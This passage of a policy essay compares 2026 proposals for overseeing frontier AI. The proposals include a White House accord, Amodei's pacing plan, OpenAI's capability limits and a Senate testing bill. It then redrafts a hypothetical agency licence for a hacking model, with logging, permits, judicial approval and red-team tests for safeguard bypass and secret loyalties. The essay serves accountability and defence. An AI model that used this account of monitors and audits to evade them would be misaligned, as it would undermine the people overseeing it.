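Winston Churchill obtained a right of consent over the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's approval. Forethought cites the agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, before the attacks on Japan. But senators who learned of the agreement in 1947 were appalled that a foreign government had a veto, and Britain gave it up in January 1948. Britain had little power to insist on keeping the veto, and the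 agreement had no supporters in Congress because it had been kept secret from Congress.

Hardware could make such a promise harder to abandon. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with two security processors, each built by a different bloc of countries. A chip would lock itself if the two processors' outputs did not match, so neither bloc could change the rules alone. The design would need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, and nobody has yet deployed such a system between rival states. For now, a drafter has to rely mostly on courts, legislatures and companies.

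### How current proposals compare

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's term for AI, is the most prominent recent agreement. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at each company:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
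- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors.

The board committee could restrain a chief executive who wanted a private, unmonitored model if its members found out and were willing to act.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies each agreed to form their team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to hold a meeting of its board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reports years later or not at all.

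Vice President Vance praised this preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The task force that negotiated the dates adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The director of national intelligence chairs it, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. So some of the officials who follow up on the companies' promises belong to institutions that want the models for themselves.

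Amodei proposed something stronger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a law that would let officials approve or block a release. The June order gave them no such authority (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Stanton (2026) describes the plan in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess each new frontier model's risks, submit it to testing and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, or even internal training, but only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would be an improvement on the letter that shut down Fable and Mythos.

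The plan would do less to stop an agency that wanted such a model for itself. If officials blocked a release and kept the copy they had tested, only the government and the developer would have the model. A drafter could close that gap by adding a sentence that forbids agencies to use a blocked model for anything except testing and repair.

Amodei would also have companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei argues still prevents a new model from immediately improving its successor (Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Either wait would slow the growth of a leader's advantage, but executives could still use the model for hacking or political strategy in the meantime.

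Two other parts of the plan help divide power. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both. With both in place, state officials and private plaintiffs could act against a company when the federal government would not.

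In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the plan relies too much on domestic rules. He wants a pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. His main concern is losing control of AI, but a treaty would also add parties that no American president can dismiss.

On the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman expects the limits to rise as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He and Brockman also write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*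 that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

A limit would make exclusive access less dangerous if the leading company had to wait while the others caught up. But the limit is based on how AI compares with people, and exclusive access depends on who has a model and who doesn't, so one agency could have sole use of a model well below the limit. Reece notes that OpenAI also wants companies to share each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Perplexity would reveal little about a model specially trained to hack.

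The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Senate by the Democratic senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the NSA's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would first have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would be fined at least $100,000 a day. At that minimum, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

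Warner's bill would spread some knowledge by letting infrastructure operators test models against their own systems before release, and by giving other agencies and researchers access to the same testing facility. A new risk board with members from several agencies, along with outside experts, would decide which abilities count as dangerous. But the NSA would run the facility, and the testing provisions do not limit what else the NSA may do with the weights or require it to delete them. The bill would make a voluntary preview a compulsory transfer without settling whether the agency may use the model for attack.

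| Proposal | Does it restrain companies? | Does it restrain the government's own use? | Who could abandon it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's recommendations | Yes | Yes, including a ban on partisan use | Depends on whether a policy, contract or law contains them |
| White House Accord | Yes, voluntarily | No | Any company, for itself |
| Amodei's plan | Yes, by law | No, though officials need a fair process to block a model | Congress, by changing the law |
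| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, if the companies agree | No | Any company, unless a law enforces it |
| Warner's bill | Yes, by law | Not in its testing provisions | Congress, by changing the law |

A bill on monitoring AI's use under Section 702, the main American law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, at least concerns the government's own conduct. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a president can veto a law that restrains him. Public affairs professor Steven Cohen told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Until Congress can override a veto, it may have more success attaching conditions to money the agencies need.

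### A six-month sole licence, redrafted

Suppose a company has built the best hacking model in the world, and an intelligence agency wants to be the only outside user of the unrestricted version for six months. The agency's lawyers send the draft in the left column. The draft is invented, but several of its clauses resemble terms described earlier.

| Original clause | Fault | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
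| The Agency has sole use of the model for six months. | Open-weight models may catch up in four to seven months, so defenders could miss most of the benefit. A "sole" licence also usually lets the owner keep using the product, so the Company's executives would still have it. | The Agency, the civilian cyber agency and the legislature's audit office get the same version on the same day. Vetted software maintainers and infrastructure operators follow on day 31. Company staff use it under the same logging rules. |
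| The Company delivers the weights to the Agency. | The Agency could copy or retrain the model, and nobody could stop it. | The weights stay at a guarded site that neither side can enter alone. The model runs on 30-day permits, which the Company and the audit office must both sign. |
| The Agency may use the model for any lawful purpose. | This adds no limit to those already in law. | The Agency may find and repair flaws, test its own networks and spy on approved foreign targets. It may not target anyone inside the country. The Company trains the model to refuse such requests. |
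| The head of the Agency approves operations. | One person can start an attack. | An Agency officer and a judge approve each target. In an emergency the officer can start alone, but work stops after three days without the judge's approval. |
| The Agency keeps such records as it thinks fit. | It can leave out whatever would embarrass it. | The site records every request and answer. The audit office checks the logs against chip use and reports monthly to legislators from all main parties. |
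| The Agency owns everything it finds. | It can keep every flaw secret indefinitely. | The Agency reports each flaw to the maintainer within seven days, unless a board with civilian members votes to keep it. Each such vote lapses after 90 days. |
| The Company may not disable the model or reveal this agreement. | A company that discovers misuse can neither stop it nor warn anyone. | The Company may refuse to sign the next permit, and must give the audit office its reasons. The parties publish the agreement except for details that would help an attacker. |
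| The Agency may renew the licence by notice. | The exception could last for ever. | Access ends after six months. Renewal needs a new agreement and new money from the legislature. The Agency gives up its exploits and hidden access, and reports any flaws it still holds. |

The redraft removes the sole licence because no rewording could have made it compatible with the other clauses, which depend on someone outside the Agency knowing the model well enough to tell when its user is lying. The Agency still gets access 30 days before most defenders, which is long enough to check its own networks.

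The Agency would object that a permit might expire while its officers were inside a hostile network. The parties could address this reasonable fear by letting an approved operation continue for another 14 days under the same logging. The Agency would also not want the Company to see its targets, so the audit office alone could read the logs and tell the Company only whether the Agency had kept the terms. The Company would then be signing permits partly on trust, but it would otherwise learn many state secrets.

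If the Agency demanded further concessions, the drafter could accept a longer deadline for reporting flaws or publish fewer terms. The drafter should give up the monthly permits and the outside logs last, because without them nobody could detect or stop a breach of the rest of the agreement.

In the United States, the audit office could be the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head only Congress can remove. Intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits, so its rights would need to be explicit, preferably in a law. The judge's role would also need a law, and a president would probably argue that courts have no proper role in approving operations against foreigners. The Company's signature is the weakest protection, because after what happened to Anthropic, a company might sign whatever the government proposed.

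Before anyone signs, the parties should try to get around the agreement. Forethought recommends that a team of testers try to get access to a model without safeguards, and to insert secret loyalties, under conditions as realistic as possible. For this licence, a tester could pose as the head of the Agency and order a search of an opposition leader's email. Under the original draft, the search would need no approval from outside the Agency, and outsiders would be unlikely to learn of it. Under the redraft, the model should refuse, the judge would have to approve the target, and the audit office would see the attempt in the logs. The parties should repeat the exercise whenever the judge, the auditors or the model changes.
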